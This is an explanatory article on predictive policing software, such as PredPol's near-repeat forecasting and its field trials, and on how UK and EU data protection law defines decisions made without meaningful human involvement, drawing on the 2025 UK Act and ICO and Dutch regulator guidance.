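# Meaningful human involvement and the legal status of predictive policing tools

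## What do predictive policing tools produce, and who acts on it?

Predictive policing tools are software that uses past data to estimate where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. Police forces in the United States adopted them first, early in this century, and forces in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and other European countries followed. Most forces use the estimates to decide where to send patrols. Some also use them to decide which people to watch, warn or offer help.

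Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives people special protection against significant decisions made by computer without meaningful human involvement. Police forces say that their forecasts only assist officers, who make the decisions. Judging that claim requires knowing what the software produces and who handles its output before an officer meets anyone on the street.

### Places and people

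A place-based forecast ranks areas and times by expected crime, without naming anyone. A person-based score estimates the risk that a named individual will offend or become a victim. Police forces have adopted place-based tools more widely, according to Lynskey's *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law* (2019). Her main example of a person-based tool comes from Chicago, where the police department analysed the networks of people it had arrested, drew up a "heat list" of those likely to be involved in serious crime, and sent them letters warning of the charges they might face. In England, Durham Constabulary's HART tool scored people in custody for their risk of reoffending.

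Place-based methods also differ in their inputs. PredPol, the best-known commercial product, uses the type, location and time of each past crime. Risk terrain modelling adds features of the surroundings, such as bars, parks or badly lit streets, so a place can rank high partly because of what is there.

### Inside a near-repeat forecast

The idea behind PredPol comes from seismology. An earthquake makes further shocks nearby more likely for a while, and some crimes, especially burglary, follow a similar pattern. One break-in raises the chance of another nearby soon after. Criminologists call this a near repeat. Lynskey notes that only a fraction of crimes fit the pattern.

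*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the method in detail and reports tests of it with the Los Angeles Police Department and Kent Police. The mathematician George Mohler and the anthropologist P. Jeffrey Brantingham, who both co-wrote the paper, co-founded PredPol. Staff of both police forces were also co-authors.

The software first divides the map into squares of 150 by 150 metres. (The commercial product's squares measure 500 by 500 feet, as The Markup (2021) reported, which is almost the same.) Whenever the force records a crime of the chosen types, its database sends the date, time, type and address to the company's servers, which place the crime in a square. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews crime programmes, adds that the model uses crime incidents only, both those that residents report and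 those that police discover. For each square the software then computes a rate of expected crime:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θ · ω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the rate in that square at time t. The background rate μ reflects how much crime the square has had over the past 365 days. The sum runs over the square's earlier crimes, at times tᵢ, each of which raises the rate by an amount that fades over time. θ is the average number of follow-on crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how fast the effect fades.

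In an invented example, a quiet square has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day (between three and four a year), θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary there adds about 0.018 to the square's rate the next day, nearly tripling it to 0.028. The square now ranks above a busier one with a background rate of 0.02 and no recent crime. A month later, the addition has shrunk to 0.001 and the busier square ranks higher again.

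The software automatically estimates μ, θ and ω from past crimes. It starts with a guess and calculates, for each crime, the probabilities that it belonged to the background and that an earlier crime triggered it. It then re-estimates the three values using those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values settle. In the trials, the software reran this process every day at 4am, ranked all the squares and mapped the top 20 for each shift.

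Most officers who go to a forecast square will not encounter the forecast crime there during their shift, because a square can rank high and still have a low probability of crime. In Maidstone, one of the two Kent districts, 60 crimes occurred in the software's squares over 58 days. At 20 squares a shift and two shifts a day, that is roughly one crime for every 40 squares. AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Policing*, an explainer from a German research and advocacy group, cites a lower rate from Plainfield, New Jersey, where fewer than 0.5% of 23,631 forecasts matched a reported crime.

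### From crime record to street search

Suppose a tool ranks the squares on an English police force's map, and an inspector approves the top 20 as the patrol plan for a shift. An officer patrolling one of those squares then stops and searches a man.

Human choices affect the ranking before the software produces it. Residents decide whether to report a crime, and officers discover some offences only because they are nearby, so the records partly reflect earlier patrols. Someone also has to choose the crime types, the size of the squares and how far back the data should go, and different choices would rank different squares highest. Mohler and colleagues chose 150 metres because it matched a city block in Foothill, one of the Los Angeles divisions, and they acknowledge that their choice of 365 days was subjective.

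The software ranks the squares automatically. The inspector could then remove a square where roadworks have emptied the street, add one that the software missed, send fewer officers, or approve the list unchanged. In the Los Angeles trial, patrol commanders logged in before each shift and printed the map, and officers received it at roll call. Mohler and colleagues describe no step at which a commander revised the squares. The trial's design would have made an informed revision difficult anyway, because on some days a human analyst chose the squares instead of the software, and commanders did not know that there were two kinds of map, which looked identical.

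Officers had more discretion. The department told them to use their available time to "get in the box" and left the tactics to them. The officer in the invented case can likewise drive through the square in two minutes, spend an hour talking to shopkeepers, or look for people to stop. The officer also decides whether to search the man, and this is the only decision in the chain that anyone makes with him in mind. The inspector can change where the officer goes but has never heard of the man, and the ranking does not refer to him.

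### The case for the tools

Patrol time is scarce, and crime clusters in particular places. Random patrol does very little because officers spend most of their hours where hardly any crime happens. Concentrated patrol can work, but it takes many officer hours. Mohler and colleagues cite an experiment in Philadelphia in which hotspots with foot patrols had 23% fewer crimes than comparable areas, with officers on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week. They think one or two hours a day in a hotspot is more realistic for many forces. Choosing the right streets matters more when patrols are that short.

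Police forces already make that choice without software, so the fair comparison is between the software and a human analyst. Mohler and colleagues made that comparison in two ways. In silent tests, they scored each method only on squares that officers had not received. The share of crimes that fell inside the squares was as follows.

| District | Software | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
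| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

These shares are more substantial than they look, because the squares covered little ground. Those in Maidstone took up 0.11% of the district. The Kent analyst also needed three to four hours a day to place 80 squares.

The other comparison was a field trial in three Los Angeles divisions, totaling 510 test days. Each day, officers received either the software's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. Patrols that followed the software's map cut crime by an average of 7.4%. Patrols that followed the analyst's map had less than half that effect, too little to distinguish from chance.

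The trial is respectable evidence because the same officers worked under both conditions without knowing which was which. AlgorithmWatch overstates its case when it says there is a "complete lack of evidence" that predictive systems reduce the crime they target. But this is one trial, the product's co-founders co-wrote the paper, and results elsewhere have been weaker. A pilot of the German tool PRECOBS in Baden-Württemberg had only moderate effects on burglary. A fall in crime also doesn't answer the objection about who lives in the targeted squares. The Markup found that in 27 jurisdictions, most of those it studied, low-income households were over-represented in the neighbourhoods that PredPol targeted most.

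### Who uses them

Amnesty International UK's 2025 report *Automated Racism* found that at least 33 British police forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used tools to predict crime or profile people. Of these, 32 had used geographic tools and 11 had used tools aimed at individuals, so ten had used both. West Midlands Police, for example, has mapped expected knife crime since 2021 and serious violence since 2022. The Metropolitan Police's Violence Harm Assessment profiles individuals from intelligence reports and can include people who have never offended. Amnesty campaigns for a ban, and its count needs some care because it covers past as well as current use. Kent, the first British force to buy PredPol, had dropped it by the end of 2019. The count also groups fairly simple risk mapping with more elaborate prediction.

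The British government has since begun to supply maps centrally. In April 2026 it announced in *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* that the Home Office had shared with police a national map of knife crime hotspots as small as 0.1 square kilometres, more than four times the size of a PredPol square. Over £26 million will go to the 27 forces whose areas account for 90% of knife crime in England and Wales, to pay for more patrols, cameras, live facial recognition and knife-detecting arches in the mapped hotspots. The announcement describes a map of where knife crime concentrates and does not mention forecasting.

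Its planned successor goes further. It is a map intended to "detect, track and predict" concentrations of serious crime by 2030, according to *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* from UKRI, the UK's public research funder. The second phase, to build an AI-powered map at street level, began in April 2026, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme to Make Britain's Streets Safer* (2026). In the same article, the head of the National Police Chiefs' Council welcomed the investment as a way to prevent harm more effectively. The government has said that the work will examine how to combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the behaviour patterns of known offenders, neither of which PredPol used.

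A new national centre will also test AI tools and roll them out to every force in England and Wales. Its funding is £75 million over three years, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). The technology news site DIGIT reported that the centre will keep a registry of the AI that forces deploy. The registry could show which of the tools in Amnesty's count are still in use.

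Elsewhere in Europe, Dutch police built their own mapping system, CAS. AlgorithmWatch lists place-based tools in Berlin, where the system is called kbO, and in other German cities. It also reports that the states of Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia use software from the American company Palantir. This software searches and merges police databases rather than mapping hotspots, and it can link a suspect to people who met him by chance. Police in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart stopped using PRECOBS because they had too little crime data for reliable forecasts.

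### Personal data and the police rules

Data protection law applies only to personal data, meaning information relating to a person who is identified or can be identified, known as the data subject. Information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect. In *Nowak*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. In *Breyer*, it held that a website visitor's changing internet address could be personal data for the site's operator, because the operator had legal means of finding out who the visitor was.

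A person-based score is plainly personal data. It is less certain whether a place-based forecast is too. The address and time of a burglary name no one, but the police could combine them with camera footage or phone records to find out who was there, and the forecast is meant to influence how officers treat the people in an area. Lynskey concludes that such tools probably process personal data, though an earlier, narrower court ruling leaves room for doubt. Dutch police took the view that CAS does not process personal data. Human analysts can rely more on personal data than the software does. The Kent analyst who competed with the software worked mainly from the homes and workplaces of known offenders and their associates.

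Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as behaviour or location. A score for a person's risk of reoffending fits this definition. A ranking of map squares is hard to call profiling, even when some personal data went into it, because it evaluates places rather than people.

Police work also has its own data protection rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) excludes processing by "competent authorities", such as police forces, when they act to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime. That processing falls under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 in the EU and Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 in the UK. Which rules apply depends on both the body and its purpose. A force that passes data to a software company to forecast crime acts under the police rules, but if it passes the same data to social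 services for a purpose other than law enforcement, the GDPR governs the transfer. In the invented case, a police force ranks squares to prevent crime, so any personal data in the ranking fall under Part 3.

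## What is a decision "based solely on automated processing"?

A decision is based solely on automated processing when no human plays a meaningful part in taking it. UK law has defined the phrase this way since 2025. EU legislation uses the same phrase without a definition, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much a human must do.

Whether a decision is solely automated matters more in the EU than in Britain. In EU member states, police may not take a solely automated decision that significantly harms someone unless legislation authorises it. British police worked under much the same rule until February 2026, but they can now take most such decisions if they follow certain procedures.

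### From the 1995 directive to the police rules

The rule is older than predictive policing. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness, performance at work or conduct.

That right did not extend to policing. At the time, the EU treaties kept police cooperation in a separate "pillar", with weaker court oversight and less stringent lawmaking. Lynskey notes that no EU legislation governed how police used personal data for domestic purposes until the Law Enforcement Directive. A 2008 framework decision contained a similar rule for police, but it covered only data passed between member states.

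The EU adopted replacements for both texts in 2016. The general rule is in Article 22 of the GDPR, and the rule for police is in Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive.

| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 11 Law Enforcement Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A right of the data subject | A prohibition that member states must enact |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | Adverse legal, or significant |
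| Exceptions | Contract, explicit consent, or authorisation by law | Authorisation by law |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a chance to contest the decision (contract and consent only) | Human intervention |
| Sensitive data | Only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Only with suitable safeguards |

The wording of Article 22 caused a long argument over whether it creates only a right or a prohibition. If it is only a right, a company might be free to automate its decisions until someone objects, whereas a prohibition means the company needs an exception from the start. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it is a prohibition, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Article 11 is not ambiguous in this way, because it requires member states to prohibit the decisions.

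The word "adverse" matters less than the exceptions, since few people challenge a decision that favours them. Article 11 leaves out the exceptions for contract and consent, so police need legislation to authorise solely automated decisions. A police force has no contract with the people it investigates, and someone in custody can hardly give free consent.

Lynskey criticises the directive for omitting some of the GDPR's due-process safeguards, and asks whether the lower protection is compatible with the right to data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But the GDPR's longer list applies only where an organisation relies on contract or consent. Where legislation authorises the decision, which is the only legal basis available to police, Article 22 of the GDPR requires "suitable measures" without specifying any. Article 11 of the directive at least specifies human intervention.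 The directive's preamble also mentions an explanation of the decision and a chance to challenge it, but a preamble only guides interpretation.

### What changed in Britain

Sections 49 and 50 of the Data Protection Act 2018 put Article 11 into UK law. Section 49 barred police from taking a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised it. If a force took such a decision with that legal basis, section 50 required it to notify the person in writing. The person then had a month to ask the force either to reconsider or to take a new decision that was not solely automated, and the force had a month to comply.

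Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced both sections with four new ones, 50A to 50D. The 2025 Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the new sections have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

Under the amended Data Protection Act 2018, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". A decision can therefore count as solely automated even when a human takes part in it, for example when an inspector approves every ranking without looking at it.

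The Act does not explain what makes involvement meaningful. It only requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. This matters for person-based scores. If a custody sergeant considers only a suspect's risk score, the reliance on profiling is a reason to doubt that the sergeant's involvement was meaningful. It matters much less for a ranking of map squares, which evaluates places. Other criteria, such as whether the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, come from regulators and courts. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the new law to police in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025). When the ICO updated that page in June 2026, its guidance on automated decisions was still a draft.

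For the intelligence services, the 2025 Act uses the phrase "entirely automated" and defines it as a process that gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. The inspector's chance to remove a square would be enough to take a decision outside that definition, even if the inspector never used it. Parliament did not use those words for the police, which is good evidence that a police force needs to show more than an unused chance to intervene.

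A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect on the data subject or a "similarly significant adverse effect". The old section 49 required legal effects to be adverse but not other significant effects, and Article 11 still takes that approach. The UK's general rules for other organisations, which the 2025 Act also rewrote, do not use the word "adverse". The word could matter for a tool like Durham's HART, which classed some suspects as moderate risk and so eligible for a rehabilitation programme. Under the police rules, refusing someone a place could be a significant decision, but offering one is not, however much it changes the person's life.

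### Four safeguards and an exemption

Suppose an English force lets software decide which suspects to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. The software turns down a woman because her risk score is high, and no one at the force looks at her case. Before February 2026 the force would have needed a law that required or authorised this. Now it can run the system if it has four safeguards in place. Under section 50C, it must:

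- give her information about the decision;
- enable her to make representations about it;
- enable her to obtain human intervention;
- enable her to contest it.

All four apply after the automated decision. Unlike the old section 50, section 50C sets no deadlines, so the Act does not limit how long the force can take to tell the woman or to answer her.

The force can omit the four safeguards if it needs the exemption for one of the reasons listed in the Act and reconsiders the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

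The listed reasons are to avoid obstructing an official inquiry, to avoid prejudicing the prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of crime, and to protect public security, national security or the rights of others. Preventing and detecting crime is most of what a police force does, so the list looks very broad, but the word "required" limits it. The force that turned the woman down would struggle to explain how telling her could damage an investigation.

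Covert work is different because a man flagged by software as a likely drug courier could move the drugs if the force had to tell him. The exemption makes sense there, but it also allows the decision to take effect before anyone has considered it. Officers might stop and search the man's car because of the flag, and a human might reconsider the flag the next morning. Even then, Section 50C does not require the force to tell him about the decision, and he can't contest a careless reconsideration he never learns of.

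The ICO calls the reconsideration "a new safeguard", while the government's guidance on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 calls this provision an exemption to the safeguards. The government's description is more accurate because the reconsideration replaces the other four safeguards.

The old prohibition still applies to sensitive processing, which includes the use of data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and of health, genetic and some biometric data. Section 50B bars a solely automated significant decision based even partly on such data, unless the decision rests entirely on data that the person has explicitly consented to the force using, or the law requires or authorises the decision. Under the general rules, other organisations relying on the second exception must also show a substantial public interest. Section 50B would rarely affect a tool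 like PredPol, which used only crime records, but it could well affect one that combines police records with health or social services data.

### The power to define meaningful involvement

Section 50D lets a minister decide by regulation that there "is, or is not" meaningful human involvement in a particular type of case. The power covers both the original decision and any later reconsideration. A minister could, for instance, declare that an inspector's approval of a patrol ranking always counts as meaningful, or that approval of a whole list at once never does. Such regulations can amend the definition in section 50A. The minister has a similar power to decide which effects count as similarly significant.

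The minister can make regulations that add safeguards, impose further requirements on the existing four, or specify that a particular measure does not satisfy them, but cannot remove any of the four. No similar limit protects the definition of meaningful involvement, so a minister could reduce the number of people who get the safeguards by declaring more kinds of human involvement to be meaningful. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations, but could not amend them.

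Ministers do not appear to have used the power. The official text of the Act, current to 10 February 2026, contains no amendment made under that power, and the ICO's June 2026 page for police mentions no regulations of this kind. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a minister can make regulations without amending the Act.

### The four conditions

The safeguards in section 50C apply only if four conditions hold together:

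1. **Personal data.** The decision rests at least partly on personal data.
2. **A decision in relation to a data subject.** The force takes the decision about a particular person.
3. **A significant adverse effect.** The decision has an adverse legal effect on that person or a similarly significant adverse one.
4. **No meaningful human involvement.** No human plays a meaningful part in taking the decision.

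Article 11 has almost the same structure, although an effect that is not legal need only be significant.

Police forces usually argue about the fourth condition, which is the only one the inspector's approval of the patrol plan affects. If the inspector stopped checking the plan and the software sent the 20 squares straight to the officers' phones, that condition would probably be met. The man an officer later searched still could not claim the safeguards unless the ranking used personal data, was a decision in relation to him, and had a significant adverse effect on him. The search itself clearly concerns him and has a legal effect, because he must submit to it, but the officer decides to carry it out.

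The rehabilitation system is an easier case. A risk score is personal data, and the refusal concerns one named woman and exposes her to prosecution. Only the fourth condition is open to dispute, so the quality of human review can determine whether the rule applies to person-based scores.

### What a force loses without a human

In an EU member state, a police force that ran the rehabilitation system without meaningful human involvement would be acting unlawfully unless national legislation authorised this and provided safeguards. Writing to the woman to offer her a review would not make it lawful. The force would have to add meaningful human involvement or wait for such legislation.

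In England, the same force would mainly have procedural duties. It would have to set up a way to inform people, hear from them and review their cases, or meet the conditions of the exemption. If it did neither, it would breach the Act, but it could comply in future without involving a human in every decision. Something like the EU position would apply only if the force used sensitive data.

Under section 49, a token reviewer who clicked "approve" could make an unlawful decision appear lawful, so forces had a strong reason to describe their tools as assistance. That reason is now weaker, because a force can in principle automate openly and offer people a proper review afterwards. But forces still have some incentive to claim meaningful human involvement, because it spares them from telling every affected person about a decision, which takes staff time and invites challenges.

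### The objections of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, while the bill was before Parliament, 26 organisations and five academics opposed its police provisions in *Law enforcement use of Automated Decision-Making*, a joint letter to the Home Secretary and the Technology Secretary. The signatories included Big Brother Watch, Liberty, Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute.

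The signatories' main objection was that the bill reversed the existing rule. Police had needed legal authority to make any significant decision solely by automated means, but under the bill they would need it only for decisions that used sensitive data. The signatories warned that police could automate decisions based on people's postcodes, socioeconomic status, inferred emotions or even regional accents.

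They also argued that the restriction on sensitive data would be easy to avoid. A postcode can stand in for race, and an occupation for sex, so a tool can disadvantage a group without using any data that the law treats as sensitive. In its own impact assessment, the government accepted that people with protected characteristics such as race, gender and age were more likely to face discrimination from automated decisions, because of historical bias in the data. The argument about avoidance is the letter's best point, because section 50B depends on which data a force uses, and bias can enter through data that look harmless. Equality law still applies, but the signatories noted that people would first have to discover the automated decision and then try to prove its discriminatory effect.

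The exception for decisions "authorised by law" also worried them. They expected police to interpret it broadly, relying on common law and on statutes that predate the technology. They said that seven forces had already done this to justify live facial recognition. The old section 49 contained the same exception for every kind of data, so the objection applies equally to it.

The letter is weaker on the safeguards, which it describes as "completely disregarded" whenever a force considers that automation may protect public or national security. Under the law as enacted, the exemption must be required for the listed reason, and a human must reconsider the decision. The signatories were right, however, that some people would never find out what had happened to them.

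The letter cited HART and PredPol as the kind of tool that the bill would encourage, but Durham had designed HART to help custody officers decide, not to replace them. The old prohibition did not stop a force from using software in this way, so long as a human took the decision. Restoring section 49 would better protect people from fully automated policing but would do little about tools that forces say merely assist officers, a difficulty that the letter does not address.

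### The government's reasons

The government gives fairly general reasons for the changes in its guidance on the Act. It wanted to simplify the rules, encourage innovation and help police tackle crime, while keeping high standards of data protection. It amended the police rules to make them more consistent with the general regime, increase efficiency and allow closer work with the intelligence agencies. The guidance describes the new general regime as "a more permissive framework" and says the police provisions broadly mirror it.

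Consistency has some value, since a force works under the general rules when it manages its staff and under Part 3 when it investigates crime. But it is a weak reason for relaxing the police rules, because the police can deprive someone of their liberty, which is more serious than a company's automated refusal of a loan. The efficiency argument would be stronger if the guidance gave an example of a useful police decision that section 49 had prevented. The case for changing section 50 is clearer, because having to notify every person in writing would have made automated decisions almost useless in covert investigations.

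### The proposal to reword Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). One amendment would reword Article 22 of the GDPR. The digital rights network EDRi objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the new wording would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi also objected to a looser test for decisions that a company says are necessary for a contract, because the company could rely on that exception even if a human could have taken the decision.

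The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the first change. In April 2026 the Council's presidency circulated a compromise that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions, according to its explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The compromise accepted the looser contract test but put it in the preamble. A June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), left both points unchanged.

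The Council announced its agreed negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, for the privacy association IAPP, that talks between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament also has a position. In December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament had paused its negotiations because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged.

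The Commission's wording would not change the rule for police forecasts even if it became law. Article 22 is part of the GDPR, which does not cover police work against crime. The title of the Council's draft mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, lists the laws to be amended, and the Law Enforcement Directive is not among them. The change would directly affect a police force only in work that the GDPR covers, such as recruitment. It could affect police forecasts indirectly, because Article 11 of the Directive and Article 22 both use the phrase "based solely on automated processing" and courts can use decisions on one to interpret the other. The EU's AI Act also uses the word "solely" in its ban on certain crime predictions, but there it refers to predictions based only on profiling or personality traits, not to whether a human took part in a decision.

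## When is human involvement meaningful?

Regulators broadly agree that human involvement is meaningful when someone with the authority and competence to change a decision properly considers it before it takes effect. They developed this test mainly for organisations that assess loans, benefit claims and job applications. The UK's 2025 Act doesn't define "meaningful human involvement", and the ICO has yet to explain how the phrase applies to police, so British forces have to rely on an outdated police guide and on draft guidance for other organisations.

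### The 2018 guidelines

The usual starting point is a set of guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR. They come from the Article 29 Working Party, in which national regulators from across the EU worked together until the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) took its place. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), the Working Party adopted them in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018, and the EDPB endorsed them that May.

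The Working Party warned that an organisation could not escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and that oversight had to be more than "a token gesture". The human reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision", as the law firm Shoosmiths notes in *Humans in the lead* (2026), and must consider all the relevant data.

Meaningful involvement requires both authority and competence, which can easily belong to different people in a police force. A data analyst may understand exactly why a map square ranks high but have no power to remove it, while the superintendent who could remove it may not know how the software works.

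A reviewer who has both still contributes nothing if they routinely apply whatever the software recommends. Binns and Gallo, in *Automated Decision Making*, an early ICO blog post, explained that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation, and consider other factors as well as the input data. They also gave two reasons human review might fail in more complex systems. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The other is a lack of interpretability, because a reviewer who can't tell how the system reached its output has little to weigh up.

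The guidelines do not bind anyone in Britain, but much of their wording survives in the ICO's own guidance.

### The ICO's draft of March 2026

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on automated decision-making, which it abbreviates to ADM. The chapter that defines the test, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), has five criteria. For involvement to be meaningful, a human should:

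- assess and review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- consider the relevant data and the other factors behind the decision.

The ICO does not regard this list as exhaustive. It expects the reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions are still automated. The organisation should also record how the human was involved.

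To be meaningful, human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Reconsidering a decision afterwards may be a valuable safeguard, but the original decision remains solely automated. Someone who only enters data for the system to evaluate is not meaningfully involved. Neither is someone who only designs or builds the system, because that work happens long before any decision about a particular person and can't alter a specific outcome.

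Human choices made in advance matter more when they settle the outcome completely. In the ICO's example, a business decides which payment cards it accepts, and software then accepts or rejects each card. The business has decided the outcome for each card, because the software only applies its rule. A police force that sent a patrol wherever three burglaries had occurred in a week would similarly have decided in advance where patrols go. A force that uses a near-repeat model leaves more of the evaluation to the software, since the model estimates how much each burglary should count.

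The ICO says the Act requires profiling to be considered because profiling is often complex, so a reviewer may struggle to explain or challenge the result. The ICO therefore tells organisations to assess any profiling critically.

One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement requires surprisingly little of the reviewer. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO does not say what the manager looked for. A similar example in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), shows what a review might add. An algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in later than colleagues, and the human assessor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day.

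### How far the draft reaches the police

The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to its consultation page (2026). The final version had apparently not been published by 13 November, when the contents page of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

Even in the final version, the five criteria will apply only by analogy to a police inspector's use of forecasts, because the draft interprets the UK GDPR, whereas police work against crime falls under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018. In its introduction to the draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO refers organisations working under Part 3 to its separate law enforcement guide.

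The UK GDPR rules and the law enforcement rules are closely analogous. Parliament used the phrase "meaningful human involvement" in both, and told organisations under both to consider how far a decision relies on profiling. The ICO also wants the two to be consistent. In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), it rejected the option of updating only its UK GDPR guidance, partly because this would leave risks in law enforcement unaddressed. It plans to consult selected stakeholders, rather than the public, on the police version of the guidance.

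The existing police guide, the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, is marked as under review and still describes the prohibition that Parliament replaced, but its account of human intervention remains useful. It requires a force to analyse the decision carefully and consider "all the available input and output data", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Taken literally, the data requirement is stricter than the 2026 draft, which refers only to relevant data. The draft's test is more realistic for patrol planning, because an inspector could hardly read a year of crime records before every shift.

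The guide also states, without giving figures, that solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes are "rarely used in the law enforcement context". This may well be true of decisions in which no human takes any part, but the legal category also includes decisions that a human approves without considering them. Finding out how common those are requires examining how reviewers work, as the ICO has done in recruitment.

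### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO examined employers that use software to score job candidates, and published its findings in 2026 while the draft guidance was open for consultation. The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went through. But the evidence suggested that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

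In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and also shows the manager the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated.

This manager had access to the relevant information, training in the review process and the power to choose differently, but gave real consideration only to the green candidates, not the red ones. The manager's involvement could therefore be meaningful in one decision and not in another made with the same software on the same day. The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who weighs every candidate's score, profile and answers, and also has the CVs, before deciding on each one.

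In this chapter the ICO doesn't say how many employers fell short or how long managers spent on each candidate, and it describes the evidence only as "suggesting" that managers were unlikely to review low scorers. Still, police forces make the same argument as the employers, and it did not hold up against the evidence of what the managers did.

The recruitment findings also cast doubt on the ICO's estimate of how common automated decisions are. In its impact assessment, the ICO notes that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, and that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead. It infers that true automation is rare because many systems keep some human involvement, but that involvement may not be enough to count as meaningful. The statement in the police guide has the same weakness if it relies on how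 forces describe their own tools.

Enforcement has so far done little to settle how much human involvement is enough. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority therefore did not have to judge the quality of any human review. Uber has appealed (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

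### Time, pressure and other working conditions

The Dutch authority has given the most practical account of what makes a review effective. It consulted on a draft in March 2025 and published the final guidance that July. Unlike the ICO's draft, the guidance covers police directly, because it interprets Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive as well as Article 22 of the GDPR. The authority confirmed this scope in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) but left open what counts as a decision.

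The ICO's five criteria do not include the time available for review. In its consultation draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the intervention will be. It sets no minimum, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns against daily quotas and a culture that puts efficiency first.

It also distinguishes between having authority and feeling able to use it. Reviewers who work in a strict hierarchy, or whose managers punish mistakes harshly, may hesitate to overrule an algorithm. Both conditions are easy to imagine in a police force. In Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019, for example, advisers had formal authority to override an algorithm that categorised jobseekers, but heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from the organisation often stopped them from intervening effectively. The law firm Simmons & Simmons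 describes the case in *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a summary of work by the data protection supervisor for EU institutions.

Reviewers also need to be able to consider facts that the algorithm leaves out. The Dutch authority says that otherwise the decision could still count as solely automated. This requirement goes further than the ICO's criterion about data, which covers only what the decision was based on. It suits patrol planning well, because an inspector's main advantage over the software is knowing things that are not in the crime records.

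The authority expects a competent reviewer to understand, at least in general terms, how the algorithm reaches its results. If one person can't master both the subject and the software, the authority suggests using a team. In a police force, an analyst could explain why the software selected a square, and the inspector could decide whether to send anyone there.

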